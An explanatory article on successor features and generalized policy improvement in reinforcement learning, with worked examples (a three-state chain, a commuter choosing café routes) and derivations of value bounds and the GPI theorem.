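# Successor features and generalized policy improvement: recomputing behaviour when rewards change

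## What is lost when an agent stores only how good each action is?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Successor features and generalized policy improvement are two linked techniques that let an agent work out new behaviour when the rewards change, without more training. Successor features are predictions of what will follow an action. The agent stores them separately from how much the things it predicts are worth. Generalized policy improvement is a rule for using these predictions to choose actions. *Fast reinforcement learning through the composition of behaviours* (Barreto, Hou and colleagues, 2020) traces the predictions to a 1993 paper by Peter Dayan and dates the combined method to 2016.

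Both techniques address a weakness in a simpler and very common design. In that design, the agent learns one number for each action, an estimate of the total reward the action leads to, and picks the action with the highest number. This works well while the rewards stay the same. When they change, some of the numbers become wrong, and the agent has stored nothing else it could use to correct them.

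### States, actions and values

An agent interacts with its environment in steps. At each step the environment is in some state, which is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next, such as a position in a maze or the angles and speeds of a robot's joints. The agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a single number that may be negative. The reward function is the rule that determines the reward at each step. A task is one reward function in a fixed environment, so moving the cheese in a maze creates a new task, while moving a wall creates a new environment. A policy, written π, is a rule that gives an action for every state.

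A good action now may pay off only much later, so agents aim at more than the next reward. The return is the sum of all rewards from the present step onwards, with a discount on the later ones:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number from 0 up to but not including 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts. At γ = 0.9, a reward delayed by ten more steps counts for about 35 per cent as much. Discounting also keeps the sum of rewards finite when the steps never end. For example, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

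Since chance may play a part in what happens, the agent has to work with averages. The action value Qπ(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and follows policy π from then on. The state value Vπ(s) is the same quantity when π also picks the first action. Action values obey a relation that carries the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman:

Qπ(s, a) = E[ r + γQπ(s′, π(s′)) ]

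Here E is the average over what the environment may do, r is the reward on this step and s′ is the next state. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to.

The Bellman equation makes learning practical, because the agent does not have to wait for the whole future to unfold before it adjusts an estimate. It takes one step, adds the reward to the discounted value it has already stored for the next state, and moves its old estimate some way towards that sum:

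new value = old value + α × (r + γ × stored value of next state − old value)

The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves at each update. This procedure is called temporal-difference learning, and using one stored estimate to correct another is called bootstrapping.

Action values also show the agent how to do better than its present policy. Suppose it has the values Qπ for some policy π, and forms a new policy π′ that takes, in every state, the action with the highest Qπ. The new policy is then at least as good as the old one everywhere. The general condition, which *Policy Improvement Theorem (Sutton & Barto)* (2021), a set of notes on the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, gives for two deterministic policies, is this:

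if Qπ(s, π′(s)) ≥ Vπ(s) in every state s, then Vπ′(s) ≥ Vπ(s) in every state s

The left-hand side is the value of following π′ for one step and then returning to π. If this is at least as good as following π from every state, then following π′ permanently is also at least as good. The proof applies the condition repeatedly. The condition also holds in the state where the first step ends, so two steps of π′ followed by π are at least as good as one, three are at least as good as two, and so on. Each application delays the return to π by another step, and discounting shrinks the contribution of the rewards after that return towards zero, so in the limit only the value of π′ remains. If the single step is strictly better in some state, π′ is strictly better there too. In an environment with finitely many states and actions, an agent that alternates between evaluating its policy and improving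 it in this way will reach an optimal policy.

The values the agent uses to choose the new action and the values the theorem compares are all totals of rewards from the same reward function. If that function changes after the agent has learned Qπ, the action with the highest stored value may be a poor one, and the theorem does not rule this out.

### A chain of three states

An agent moves through three states in order, from A to B to C. The step out of C ends the episode and gives a reward of 10, and the other steps give no reward. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the step out of C is worth 10, the step from B to C is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the step from A to B is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. After enough passes through the chain, the agent has stored these three numbers.

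Now the reward at C changes from 10 to −10. The agent starts at B and walks through C to the end several times, without returning to A. Let α be 1, so that each update replaces the old value. On the first pass, the update at B still uses the stored value of 10 at C, so B's value stays at 9. The step out of C then lowers C's value to −10. On the second pass, B's value falls to −9. A's value doesn't change, because the learning rule updates only the entry for the state and action that the agent has just gone through.

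| Going on from | Stored value before the change | Stored value after repeated walks from B | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.1 | 8.1 | −8.1 |
| B | 9 | −9 | −9 |
| C | 10 | −10 | −10 |

So far the error at A is harmless, since the agent has only one action there. It would matter if A had a second action that ended the episode immediately with a reward of 5. Before the change, continuing was the better choice because it was worth 8.1. After the change, the agent should take the 5, but it continues towards a loss because it still uses the outdated 8.1, even though its own table has −9 for the next state.

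With α at 1, one step from A to B corrects the stored value at A. Practical step sizes are smaller, because an agent in a noisy environment should not discard an estimate after one observation. At α = 0.1, with B already at −9, the stored value at A falls below 5 only after the agent has taken the step three times and turns negative only after seven, and the agent loses reward each time.

An estimate that is too low can last much longer. Suppose the agent has learned that going on from A is worth −8.1, and the reward at C then returns to 10. Even if the agent finds the new reward on walks that start from B, it will still choose the 5 at A. It will never take the step that would correct its estimate unless its designers make it sometimes try actions that look worse.

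In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, a 2005 paper on how brains choose between actions, Daw, Niv and Dayan use the word "caching" for storing a single summary of long-run value. They write that cached values take little computation to use but are "divorced from the outcomes themselves". The 8.1 at A came from a reward of 10 discounted over two steps, but the agent stored only the result. An immediate reward of 8.1 would have left the same entry. News about C should change the value in one case but not the other, and the agent cannot work out from the value alone which case applies.

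The same thing happens when only the agent's preferences change. Barreto and colleagues describe a commuter who can stop for coffee on the way to the office. One route has length 4 and passes a café with three-star coffee. If each unit of distance counts for −1.5 and each star for 1, the route is worth (−1.5 × 4) + (1 × 3) = −3, and a caching agent stores only the −3. A route of length 2 with no coffee would also be worth −3. On a day when coffee does not matter, the long route drops to −6 and the short one stays at −3, but the agent's two stored values are still equal.

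Barreto and colleagues point out that training a separate table of values for every possible set of preferences takes a long time, and is impossible when there are infinitely many sets. Even with only five things to care about, each at ten levels of importance, an agent would need 100,000 tables.

### Planning with a model

An agent can do better if it stores a one-step model of the environment, which records which state follows each action in each state, or with what probability. In model-based planning, the agent computes action values at decision time from this model and the current reward function. In the chain, the model records that A leads to B, B to C and C to the end. Once the agent has learned that the step out of C now brings −10, it computes −10 for C, 0.9 × −10 = −9 for B and 0.9 × −9 = −8.1 for A. It has the right value for A before it returns there, so it takes the 5.

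Barreto and colleagues note that if preferences are fixed, an agent with a model and an agent with cached values would end up choosing the same route. The model therefore helps only when the rewards change, but it requires extra work whether they change or not.

One drawback of planning is the computation it requires. With four possible actions at each step, there are about a million sequences of ten actions and about a trillion sequences of twenty. A planner can work backwards through the states, as in the chain, so that paths that meet share their calculations. The work then depends on the number of states, which can be just as unmanageable. A situation that takes thirty yes-or-no facts to describe has over a billion possible states. Daw and colleagues describe the search through branching futures as demanding in memory and time, and as prone to error because any real planner has to leave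 some branches unexplored.

The agent also has to store the model, which can be much larger than a table of cached values. For an environment with 1,000 states and four actions, a table of cached values has 4,000 entries. A complete table of transition probabilities has four million, though in an ordinary maze nearly all of them are zero. Small errors also build up when the agent chains predictions. If each one-step prediction is right 95 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, all the predictions in a chain of twenty are right only about 36 per cent of the time.

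An agent can plan less by looking only one step ahead and using its cached values from there. That is enough in the chain once B's cached value is −9, but if ten further states lie between A and B, it corrects only the decision at the state just before B and leaves the decision at A as bad as before. Many agents also store past steps and replay them between decisions, which would eventually carry B's lower value back to A. This memory is itself a rough model and takes up storage. It also still contains the old rewards of 10 from C, which the agent has to replace or outweigh, and the agent acts on outdated values until the replay has corrected them.

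An agent that can plan may still benefit from caching. Daw and colleagues simulated a rat that must press a lever and then enter a food tray to get its pellet. They gave it a planning system and a caching system, and tracked the uncertainty of each system's estimates. Early in training the planner's estimates were less uncertain, because each new observation immediately affected its estimates for all states, whereas the caching system's bootstrapping passed the same information back one step at a time. After long training, the caching system's estimates became less uncertain for the lever press, which is further from the food, but the planner's remained less uncertain for entering the tray, right next to the food. The lever result depends on the assumption that each step of search adds some error to the planner's answer, and Daw and colleagues put that error in by hand. The assumption is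 reasonable for any planner that has to prune its search, but the simulation doesn't show how large the error is in a real animal or machine.

Cached action values are quick to use but slow to correct, while planning adapts at once but needs a model of the whole environment and time to search it. Barreto and colleagues ask whether there is an intermediate solution, in which an agent stores less than a full model but still responds when its rewards change. The chain suggests a way to do this. To value going on from A under any reward at C, the agent needs only one number, 0.81, which is the discount on that reward. It does not need to know that B lies in between or to simulate the walk. Multiplying 0.81 by the old reward of 10 gives 8.1, and multiplying it by the new one gives −8.1.

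## How do successor features keep predictions apart from rewards?

The number 0.81 depends on how the agent moves through the chain and on the discount factor, but not on the reward at C. Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, showed how an agent can learn such numbers for every pair of states. He argued that, to generalize, an agent should treat two states as similar when similar states follow them. He called the table of these numbers the successor representation, which successor features later extended.

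### Counting future visits

The successor representation of a policy π is a table M with one row and one column for each state. The entry M(s, s′) is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ when the agent starts in s and follows π:

M(s, s′) = E[ 1(s₀ = s′) + γ·1(s₁ = s′) + γ²·1(s₂ = s′) + … ]

Here s₀ is the starting state, s₁ is the state one step later, and so on. The term 1(…) equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A visit now counts as 1, a visit in one step as γ, and a visit in two steps as γ². In the chain with γ = 0.9, the row for A is (1, 0.9, 0.81), because the agent is in A now, in B after one step and in C after two.

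A short calculation gives the whole table at once. Let P be the matrix whose entry P(s, s′) is the probability that the agent moves from s to s′ in one step under π. The matrix product P² then holds the two-step probabilities, P³ the three-step ones, and so on. Adding up the discounted visits gives

M = I + γP + γ²P² + γ³P³ + …

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which accounts for the visit at the start. Multiplying the series by γP reproduces it without its first term, so γPM = M − I. Moving the terms around gives (I − γP)M = I, and therefore

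M = (I − γP)⁻¹

The inverse exists because γ is below 1, which makes the terms of the series shrink towards zero. For the chain, the rows of I − γP are (1, −0.9, 0), (0, 1, −0.9) and (0, 0, 1), and the rows of M are (1, 0.9, 0.81), (0, 1, 0.9) and (0, 0, 1). Multiplying the two matrices gives the identity.

To compute values from M, the agent needs a list r of the expected reward on leaving each state. Each visit to s′ brings r(s′), so the value of s is the sum of M(s, s′) × r(s′) over all states s′, or V = Mr for all states together. With r = (0, 0, 10), the value of A is 8.1. When the agent learns that the step out of C now brings −10, it changes one entry of r, and V becomes (−8.1, −9, −10). The agent gets these correct values without going back to A.

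Some papers start counting at the next state, including the review *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024), which uses the formula M = P(I − γP)⁻¹. The row for A then becomes (0, 1, 0.9), and rewards are given for arriving in a state instead of leaving it.

In either version, M describes one policy. In an example maze from Carvalho and colleagues, the entry for one state is 0.16 if the agent wanders at random and 0.66 if it takes the shortest path to the goal, even though the walls are the same.

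### From states to features

A table with a row and a column for every state grows with the square of the number of states, so a thousand states need a million entries. A robot whose position varies continuously has no finite list of states to put in the table. Much of this detail is also unnecessary for computing rewards, since an agent that wants coffee usually cares how much coffee it will get, not where it will be standing.

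Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced visits to states with amounts of features. A feature is a measured aspect of a step, such as coffee obtained or distance walked, and φ (phi) is the list of all the features of one step. They assume that the expected reward on a step is a weighted sum of its features:

r = φ · w

The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. Each weight in w is the reward for one unit of its feature. In a fixed environment with fixed features, each choice of w defines a task. Barreto and colleagues give the example of a producer whose production line stays much the same while the prices of its goods, which correspond to w, go up and down.

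The successor features ψ (psi) of an action are the expected discounted sum of each feature after it, if the agent then follows π. Writing φ₁ for the features of the first step, φ₂ for those of the second and so on,

ψπ(s, a) = E[ φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + … ]

The action value follows in four steps from the definition of the return:

Qπ(s, a) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

= E[ φ₁·w + γφ₂·w + γ²φ₃·w + … ]

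= E[ (φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …)·w ]

= E[ φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + … ]·w

= ψπ(s, a)·w

The second line replaces each reward with its weighted features. The third factors out w, which is the same at every step. The fourth moves w outside the average. This works because w is a list of fixed numbers, and the average of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the averages. If a café serves two-star coffee on half of mornings and four-star coffee on the rest, the average is three stars, and the average reward from coffee is three times its weight, whatever that weight is. This step would fail if a second cup were worth less than the first, since the weight would then depend on what had already happened. The last line uses the definition of ψ.

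The successor representation is the special case of successor features in which each state has its own feature, equal to 1 when the agent is there and 0 otherwise. Barreto and colleagues observe that an agent needs at most one feature for each kind of step that can carry a reward. One of their test environments has four rooms with twelve objects to pick up or avoid. Each object is either present or already taken, which gives 4,096 combinations, not counting the agent's position. But the reward depends on an object's class, and there are only three classes, so four features are enough, one for each class and one for reaching the goal.

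Features can also differ between two actions in the same state. In the version of the chain where the agent at A could end the episode for a reward of 5, two features cover every rewarded action, one for taking the exit at A and one for stepping out of C.

| Action at A | ψ for the exit | ψ for the step out of C | Value when w = (5, 10) | Value when w = (5, −10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go on to B | 0 | 0.81 | 8.1 | −8.1 |
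| End the episode | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Once the second weight is −10, the agent takes the reward of 5. If the reward at C later returns to 10 and the agent discovers this on a walk from B, continuing from A is worth 8.1 again, so the agent continues, whereas a caching agent might never do so.

### One route under two sets of preferences

The commuter from the previous section can now store its routes in this form. Barreto and colleagues also rate the café's food, at five stars, so the route past it has successor features (4, 3, 5) for distance, coffee and food. The example leaves out discounting, since the trip is short. On a morning when the agent has already eaten, the weights are (−1.5, 1, 0) and the route is worth −3, as before. On a morning when the agent is hungry and cares about food as much as coffee, the weights are (−1.5, 1, 1) and the same route is worth

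(−1.5 × 4) + (1 × 3) + (1 × 5) = 2

The direct route, with successor features (2, 0, 0), is worth −3 on both mornings, so the café route is better by 5 on the hungry morning. A caching agent trained on days without hunger still values the two routes equally.

The agent can do this only because it kept a record of food on days when food was worth nothing to it. A person or a learning process had to decide in advance to record food. Barreto and colleagues call the calculation generalized policy evaluation. The agent multiplies the stored successor features of each policy it knows by the new weights to get that policy's new value.

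### Learning the predictions without rewards

An agent rarely knows P, so it has to learn ψ from experience. Successor features obey a Bellman equation of their own, with features in the place of the reward:

ψπ(s, a) = E[ φ + γψπ(s′, π(s′)) ]

The temporal-difference rule from the previous section therefore carries over, applied to each feature separately:

new ψ = old ψ + α × (φ + γ × stored ψ of next state − old ψ)

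The rule for learning successor features, ψ, contains no reward. Carvalho and colleagues compare it with the rules for learning action values and the successor representation. The three differ only in what they add up, which is rewards for action values, state visits for the successor representation and features for successor features. Because each feature takes the place of the reward in the rule, any method for learning values, including a neural network, can also learn ψ.

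A successor-feature agent initially learns no faster than an agent that caches values. Suppose it starts with all its predictions at zero, sets α to 1 and repeatedly walks through the chain from A. On the first pass it learns that stepping out of C yields one unit of the C feature. On the second pass its prediction of that feature at B becomes 0.9, and on the third its prediction at A becomes 0.81. Cached values would also take three passes, but when the reward at C changes, only the caching agent has to repeat the process.

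Rewards still influence ψ indirectly, through the choice of policy. In the 2016 algorithm of Barreto and colleagues, the next action in the update is the one with the highest ψ · w for the task the agent is learning, so the agent learns predictions for a policy that suits that task. A commuter trained only while coffee was worthless would learn to predict accurately what follows from walking straight to work, including that it yields no coffee. Those predictions would contain little about how to get coffee, however highly the commuter valued it later.

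The agent can learn about π without following it. The update uses the action π would take in the next state, even if the agent takes a different one, so the same experience can improve the predictions for several policies.

### Where the weights come from

In the simplest arrangement, a designer or user supplies the weights w. *Task Relabelling for Multi-task Transfer using Successor Features* (2022) describes this as transfer with no further training, since the agent only needs the right weights to evaluate what it has already learned. Barreto and colleagues also supplied w in an experiment with a simulated robot arm that had to reach one of twelve targets. The features were the negative distances to the targets, and the weights were 1 for the current target and 0 for the others.

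Otherwise the agent can estimate w from the rewards it observes. After a number of steps it has a set of pairs, each consisting of the features of a step and the reward that came with it. Least squares picks the weights that make the total of the squared errors, (r − φ · w)², as small as possible. An agent can also adjust the weights a little after every step:

new w = old w + α × (r − φ · old w) × φ

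The bracketed term is the reward-prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward predicted from the weights. Because this error is multiplied by φ, only the weights of features present on that step change. Unlike the rule for ψ, this rule doesn't use a stored estimate of the future. Each reward is direct evidence about the weights, so learning them is ordinary regression.

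Suppose the agent in the chain starts with the correct old weight of 10 for the step out of C and uses α = 0.1. After three steps out of C, each with a reward of −10, the weight falls to about 4.6. Going on from A is now worth about 3.7, so the agent at A prefers the 5. If ten more states lay between A and B, the agent would already have predictions for all of them, and their values would fall at the same time.

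Researchers combine these steps in different ways. In what *Successor Feature Representations* (2021) describes as the classical algorithm, an agent that has to learn its weights starts each task with random weights and corrects them after every time step. In *APS* (2021), the agent first explores without reward, learning features and predictions, and then finds the weights for a new task by linear regression on the rewards.

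McLeod, Lo and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Auxiliary Task Learning*, analysed how much the separation speeds up relearning. If the agent already has accurate successor features and then collects T observations of the new rewards, their upper bound on the squared error of its values shrinks roughly as log(T)/T. The comparable bound for an agent that learns the values directly shrinks no faster than 1/√T. At 10,000 observations these expressions are about 0.0009 and 0.01, ignoring constant factors. The comparison doesn't count the learning of ψ itself, so it applies to an agent that has been in its environment for some time.

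McLeod and colleagues also ran an experiment in a T-shaped maze with four goals, where an agent had to keep predicting the payoff of the quickest route to each goal. Some payoffs were fixed, one was noisy and one drifted over time. Over 30 runs, an agent that learned successor features and payoffs separately predicted more accurately than one that learned the values directly, especially late in training. In a version of the maze with continuous positions, both agents also replayed stored steps. Replay made the direct learner worse, because the memory was full of outdated payoffs. It helped the agent with successor features, because that agent used the old steps only to improve ψ, and the layout of the maze had not changed. The reward features were chosen by hand to suit the maze, so the result shows how well the separation works with good features.

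### What observed rewards cannot settle

Regression can learn a weight only for a feature that has varied in the data. If food has been zero on every step the agent has taken, its weight has never affected the predicted reward, so every possible weight fits the rewards equally well. The step-by-step rule leaves that weight at its previous value, which may be a random starting number or the worth of food in an earlier task. The agent will still use it in ψ · w to value a route past a restaurant.

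Features that always occur together cause a related problem. Suppose the agent has visited only the café with three-star coffee and five-star food, and that the café adds 8 to its reward. Weights of 1 for coffee and 1 for food fit this, but so do weights of 0 for coffee and 1.6 for food. Barreto and colleagues' map has a second café with five-star coffee and three-star food, which is worth 8 under the first pair of weights and 4.8 under the second. One visit there would determine the weights, but an agent using the second pair may never go.

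The agent has to come across a new reward before it can act on it. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, simulated an agent that had explored a maze at random and learned its successor representation. They then placed it several times on a square that now held a reward, so that it could learn about the reward. When they returned it to the start, it took the shortest path to that square on the first attempt, although it had never walked there for a reward.

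An agent might also get its weights from a source other than reward. In their 2016 paper, Barreto and colleagues suggest that w could be computed directly from the agent's observations, so the agent would know its task before receiving any reward. The weights could also come from people's choices. Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer a reward function from behaviour, and Barreto and colleagues note that some of this work represents values in a form close to successor features.

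This form makes it easier to infer a person's weights from their choices, because each choice gives a simple condition on the weights. Suppose someone takes the café route, (4, 3, 5), over the direct route, (2, 0, 0). If they chose what was best for them, then (2, 3, 5) · w is at least zero. With a distance weight of −1.5, three times the coffee weight plus five times the food weight must be at least 3. A coffee lover with coffee and food weights of 2 and 0 satisfies this, and so does a hungry person with weights of 0 and 1. More choices would narrow the range of possible weights but never fix their scale, because doubling all the weights leaves every preference unchanged. The inference also goes wrong if the person took the café route out of habit.

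### Noticing that the rewards have changed

An agent that estimates its own weights has to detect when they are out of date, and it can use the reward-prediction error to do this. While the weights are right, the errors average zero and stay within the usual noise. When the reward at C drops from 10 to −10, the error on the next step out of C is −20, which stands out if rewards normally vary by 1 or 2. The agent can then raise its step size, or start a new set of weights and keep the old one in case the earlier task comes back.

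Barreto and colleagues propose monitoring this error, but in their four-room experiment the agents were told whenever the task changed. An agent that has to detect changes itself needs many observations to confirm a small change in a noisy reward, and setting a low threshold for detection will produce false alarms. If a feature's worth changes but the agent doesn't encounter that feature, the change produces no error, so an agent that avoids C cannot discover this way that C has become attractive.

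Keeping two sets of numbers also helps the agent tell what kind of change has occurred. If a wall moves, the reward for each feature stays the same, so the weights still predict reward well, but the learning rule for ψ starts to show errors because different features now follow the same action. If only preferences change, the errors appear in the reward predictions instead. A caching agent has only one error signal for both cases. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) notes that most work on successor features assumes that the environment stays fixed and only w changes, then addresses the harder case in which φ and ψ must also adapt.

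### How an error in the weights spreads

Suppose that the successor features are exact and that the agent uses estimated weights w̃ instead of the true w. The error in an action value is then

ψ · w̃ − ψ · w = ψ · (w̃ − w)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of this product is at most the length of ψ times the length of w̃ − w, where the length of a list of numbers is the square root of the sum of their squares. Let φmax be the greatest length that the features of a single step can have. Since ψ is a discounted sum of such steps, its length is at most φmax × (1 + γ + γ² + …), or φmax/(1 − γ). Hence

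error in Q ≤ φmax/(1 − γ) × length of (w̃ − w)

With φmax = 1, the factor is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. An error in an agent's weights can therefore distort its values more when the agent discounts future rewards less.

The bound is for the worst case, in which the feature with the wrong weight is present on every step. In the chain, the agent meets the C feature only once, two steps ahead, so an error of 20 in its weight changes the value of going on from A by 0.81 × 20 = 16.2, well below the bound of 200. Small errors that recur can do more harm than their size suggests. McLeod and colleagues found this when their features were so coarse that ordinary squares in the maze shared features with squares near a goal. The estimated reward on those ordinary squares was slightly above zero instead of exactly zero, and ψ added up these errors along the whole route. At γ = 0.95, an error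 of 0.05 on every step changes the value by 1.

They also state a version of the bound for errors averaged over states, in which the mean squared error in the values is at most the mean squared error in the rewards divided by (1 − γ)². Their lemma allows any average that gives every state some weight, but the bound fails for some of these weightings. In the chain, suppose C has a weight of 0.001, A has nearly all the rest, and the reward estimate at C is wrong by 10. The mean squared reward error is then 0.1, and dividing by 0.01 gives a bound of 10. But the value at A is wrong by 8.1, so the mean squared value error is above 60. The inequality does hold when the weights match how often the policy visits each state in the long run. For an agent in use, a good average fit to the rewards is therefore reassuring only if the data cover the states its policy visits.

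An error in a feature's weight changes behaviour only when the competing actions differ in that feature. If every route to the office passes a café with the same food, the agent can badly misjudge the value of food and still choose correctly. But if one route has five-star food and the other has none, an error of 0.1 in the food weight shifts the difference between the routes' values by 0.5. On the morning when both routes were worth −3, that error would determine which one the agent chose.

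### What each design stores and computes

The example in the previous section had 1,000 states and four actions. With three features, it requires the following storage and decision-time computation.

| | Cached action values | Successor features | One-step model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored for each state and action | One total | Three expected sums for each policy | A probability for every possible next state |
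| Number of entries | 4,000 | 12,000 for each policy, plus 3 weights | 4,000,000, plus the reward function |
| Work to choose an action | Compare 4 numbers | 12 multiplications for each policy, then compare | A search, or repeated sweeps of about 4,000,000 multiplications |
| When the reward weights change | Relearn the totals from experience | Replace the 3 weights | Plan again with the new reward function |

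The figure for a sweep comes from Carvalho and colleagues' formula for value iteration, a standard planning method in which the work per sweep grows with the number of actions times the square of the number of states. A planner that skips impossible moves does far less work. Russek and colleagues note that the successor representation has as many entries as the square of the number of states, but the agent needs only one weighted sum to value a state at decision time.

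Successor features are smaller than a full model because they leave out the order of events. A stored 0.81 for the C feature may mean that the agent is certain to step out of C after two other steps, or that it has an 81 per cent chance of doing so immediately. Both cases have the same value under every w, so the agent can evaluate π without distinguishing them. But it can't simulate a journey, or work out from ψ alone what would happen if it left π halfway through. According to Carvalho and colleagues, a model can be used to answer almost any question about the future, given enough computing time, whereas a stored prediction can be used only for the questions it was made for.

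Successor features predict how much of each feature will follow if the agent takes a given action and then continues with policy π. Applying new reward weights to these predictions gives the exact value of doing so. But π itself does not change, and a policy learned for the old rewards may be a poor one to follow under the new ones. For this reason, Carvalho and colleagues call the recomputed values "a good first guess".

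## How does generalized policy improvement build a new policy from old ones?

After evaluating its old policies under the new weights, the agent could follow the one with the highest value, but it may then miss things that have since become valuable.

Generalized policy improvement (GPI) uses the recomputed values to choose single actions instead of whole policies. Suppose the agent's policy library holds the policies π₁ to πₙ, and write ψᵢ for the successor features of πᵢ. In state s, with reward weights w, the agent takes the action

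π(s) = argmax over a of max over i of ψᵢ(s, a) · w

For each action, the agent computes the value of taking that action and then following each stored policy, and keeps the highest value. It then takes the action with the greatest of these highest values (the argmax). The agent repeats this in each state, and a different policy may supply the highest value each time. Barreto and colleagues describe this as "stitching together" policies.

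If the library contains only one policy, generalized policy improvement is the same as the ordinary policy improvement described in the first section, applied to that policy's values under the new weights.

### Coffee, then food

The rule can produce behaviour that no stored policy contains, as in this small example. From the start, an agent can go to A, which yields one coffee, or take a direct path, which yields one food and ends the episode. From A, it can exit with nothing or go to B, which yields one food and ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9.

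The agent has learned two policies. Policy 1 is optimal when only coffee counts, with weights (1, 0) for coffee and food. It goes to A and exits. Policy 2 is optimal when only food counts, with weights (0, 1). It takes the direct path, because food at B would come one step later and count for only 0.9. From A, however, it would go to B.

Now coffee and food each become worth 1, so the weights are (1, 1). The table lists all the successor features the agent has stored and the values they give under these weights.

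| State and action | ψ₁ (coffee, food) | ψ₂ (coffee, food) | Value under policy 1 | Value under policy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, go to A | (1, 0) | (1, 0.9) | 1 | 1.9 |
| Start, direct path | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| A, exit | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| A, go to B | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

Only the first row depends on what the agent does after its first action. Going to A brings one coffee. Policy 2 then goes to B and gets one food a step later, so ψ₂ is (1, 0) + 0.9 × (0, 1) = (1, 0.9). Policy 1 exits at A, so ψ₁ is (1, 0).

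Each old policy earns 1 from the start, policy 1 by collecting a coffee and policy 2 by collecting food. A GPI agent goes to A, because that action has a value of 1.9 under policy 2, and then to B. It collects both items and earns 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, the most any policy can earn here.

The 1.9 comes from a prediction about an action that policy 2 never takes at the start. To learn this prediction, the agent must have gone to A and seen what follows. In the four-room experiment of Barreto and colleagues, the agents took a random action 15 per cent of the time, which gave them some such experience. An agent that had only ever followed policy 2 would have no reliable prediction for going to A and might never discover the better route.

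The agent does not need policy 1 in this example. Using policy 2's values alone, it would still go to A and then to B. The gain comes from ordinary policy improvement under the new weights, which successor features make possible without new learning.

The commuter, by contrast, uses two policies on the hungry morning of the previous section. It knows a route past the first café, another past the second, and a long route through a park that passes the first café and then the second. At home, the route past the first café has the highest value, so the commuter takes it. At the café it compares the routes again, and the rest of the park route is now worth more than going straight to the office, so it switches to that route. It therefore visits both cafés without the detour through the park. Barreto and colleagues give this as the best route for these preferences.

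They add that the agent would never connect the two cafés in this way unless it already knew the park route. This is true if the agent stores only whole routes. If it had predictions for every action at the first café, it could also estimate the value of walking to the second café and then taking the usual road from there to the office.

### Why the new policy is never worse than an old one

In both examples the agent did better than any policy it had stored. Barreto and colleagues proved in their 2016 paper that, if the stored values are exact, GPI never does worse than any policy in the library, from any state. Their Theorem 1 also covers values that are slightly wrong. Write Qᵢ for the true action values of πᵢ under the new rewards and Q̃ᵢ for the agent's estimates of them. Suppose that no estimate is off by more than ε (epsilon), for any policy, state or action. If π takes the action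 with the highest estimate under any policy, then

Qπ(s, a) ≥ max over i of Qᵢ(s, a) − 2ε/(1 − γ)

for every state s and action a.

The ordinary policy improvement theorem does not cover this case because the agent compares values from different policies. Let Qmax(s, a) be the highest of Q₁(s, a), Q₂(s, a) and so on. Qmax is usually not the value table of any single policy.

The proof uses the Bellman operator of the new policy π, which this section calls T. It turns any table of action values Q into another table:

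(TQ)(s, a) = E[ r + γQ(s′, π(s′)) ]

The operator T is monotone, which means that if every entry of one table is at least as high as the matching entry of another, this remains true after T acts on both. T is also a contraction, so if two tables differ by at most c, they differ by at most γc after T acts on them. The true table Qπ satisfies the Bellman equation, so T leaves it unchanged. Any other table therefore gets closer to Qπ each time T acts on it, and converges to Qπ in the limit.

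Take exact values first, so that ε is zero. For any stored policy πᵢ,

(TQmax)(s, a) = E[ r + γQmax(s′, π(s′)) ]

≥ E[ r + γQmax(s′, πᵢ(s′)) ]

≥ E[ r + γQᵢ(s′, πᵢ(s′)) ]

= Qᵢ(s, a)

The second line holds because π takes the action with the highest Qmax, so πᵢ's action cannot have a higher Qmax. The third holds because Qmax is never below Qᵢ. The last line is the Bellman equation for πᵢ.

The same argument applies to every policy in the library, so TQmax is at least Qmax everywhere. By monotonicity, applying T to both tables preserves this order, so each further application gives a table at least as high as the one before. By the contraction property, these tables approach Qπ. Hence Qπ is at least Qmax, and the new policy is at least as good as every old one.

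With errors, the agent chooses by Q̃max, the highest estimate, which differs from Qmax by at most ε. The same steps now lose a little:

TQ̃max ≥ Qmax − γε ≥ Q̃max − (1 + γ)ε

Each further application of T adds another loss, smaller than the last by a factor of γ. The losses add up to (1 + γ)ε × (1 + γ + γ² + …), which is (1 + γ)ε/(1 − γ). Going from Q̃max back to Qmax costs one more ε. The total is

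ε + (1 + γ)ε/(1 − γ) = 2ε/(1 − γ)

which completes the proof.

Barreto and colleagues note that the penalty is the same as for improving a single policy with approximate values. Combining many policies adds no term to the formula, but ε is the largest error in the whole library, so one badly learned policy can raise it.

The penalty is 20ε at γ = 0.9 and 200ε at γ = 0.99, but the actual loss may be much smaller. In the coffee-and-food example, the value of the right action exceeds that of the next best by 0.9 at the start and by 1 at A. Errors below 0.45 cannot reverse either choice, so the agent still earns 1.9, although the theorem's bound on the loss is 9 at ε = 0.45.

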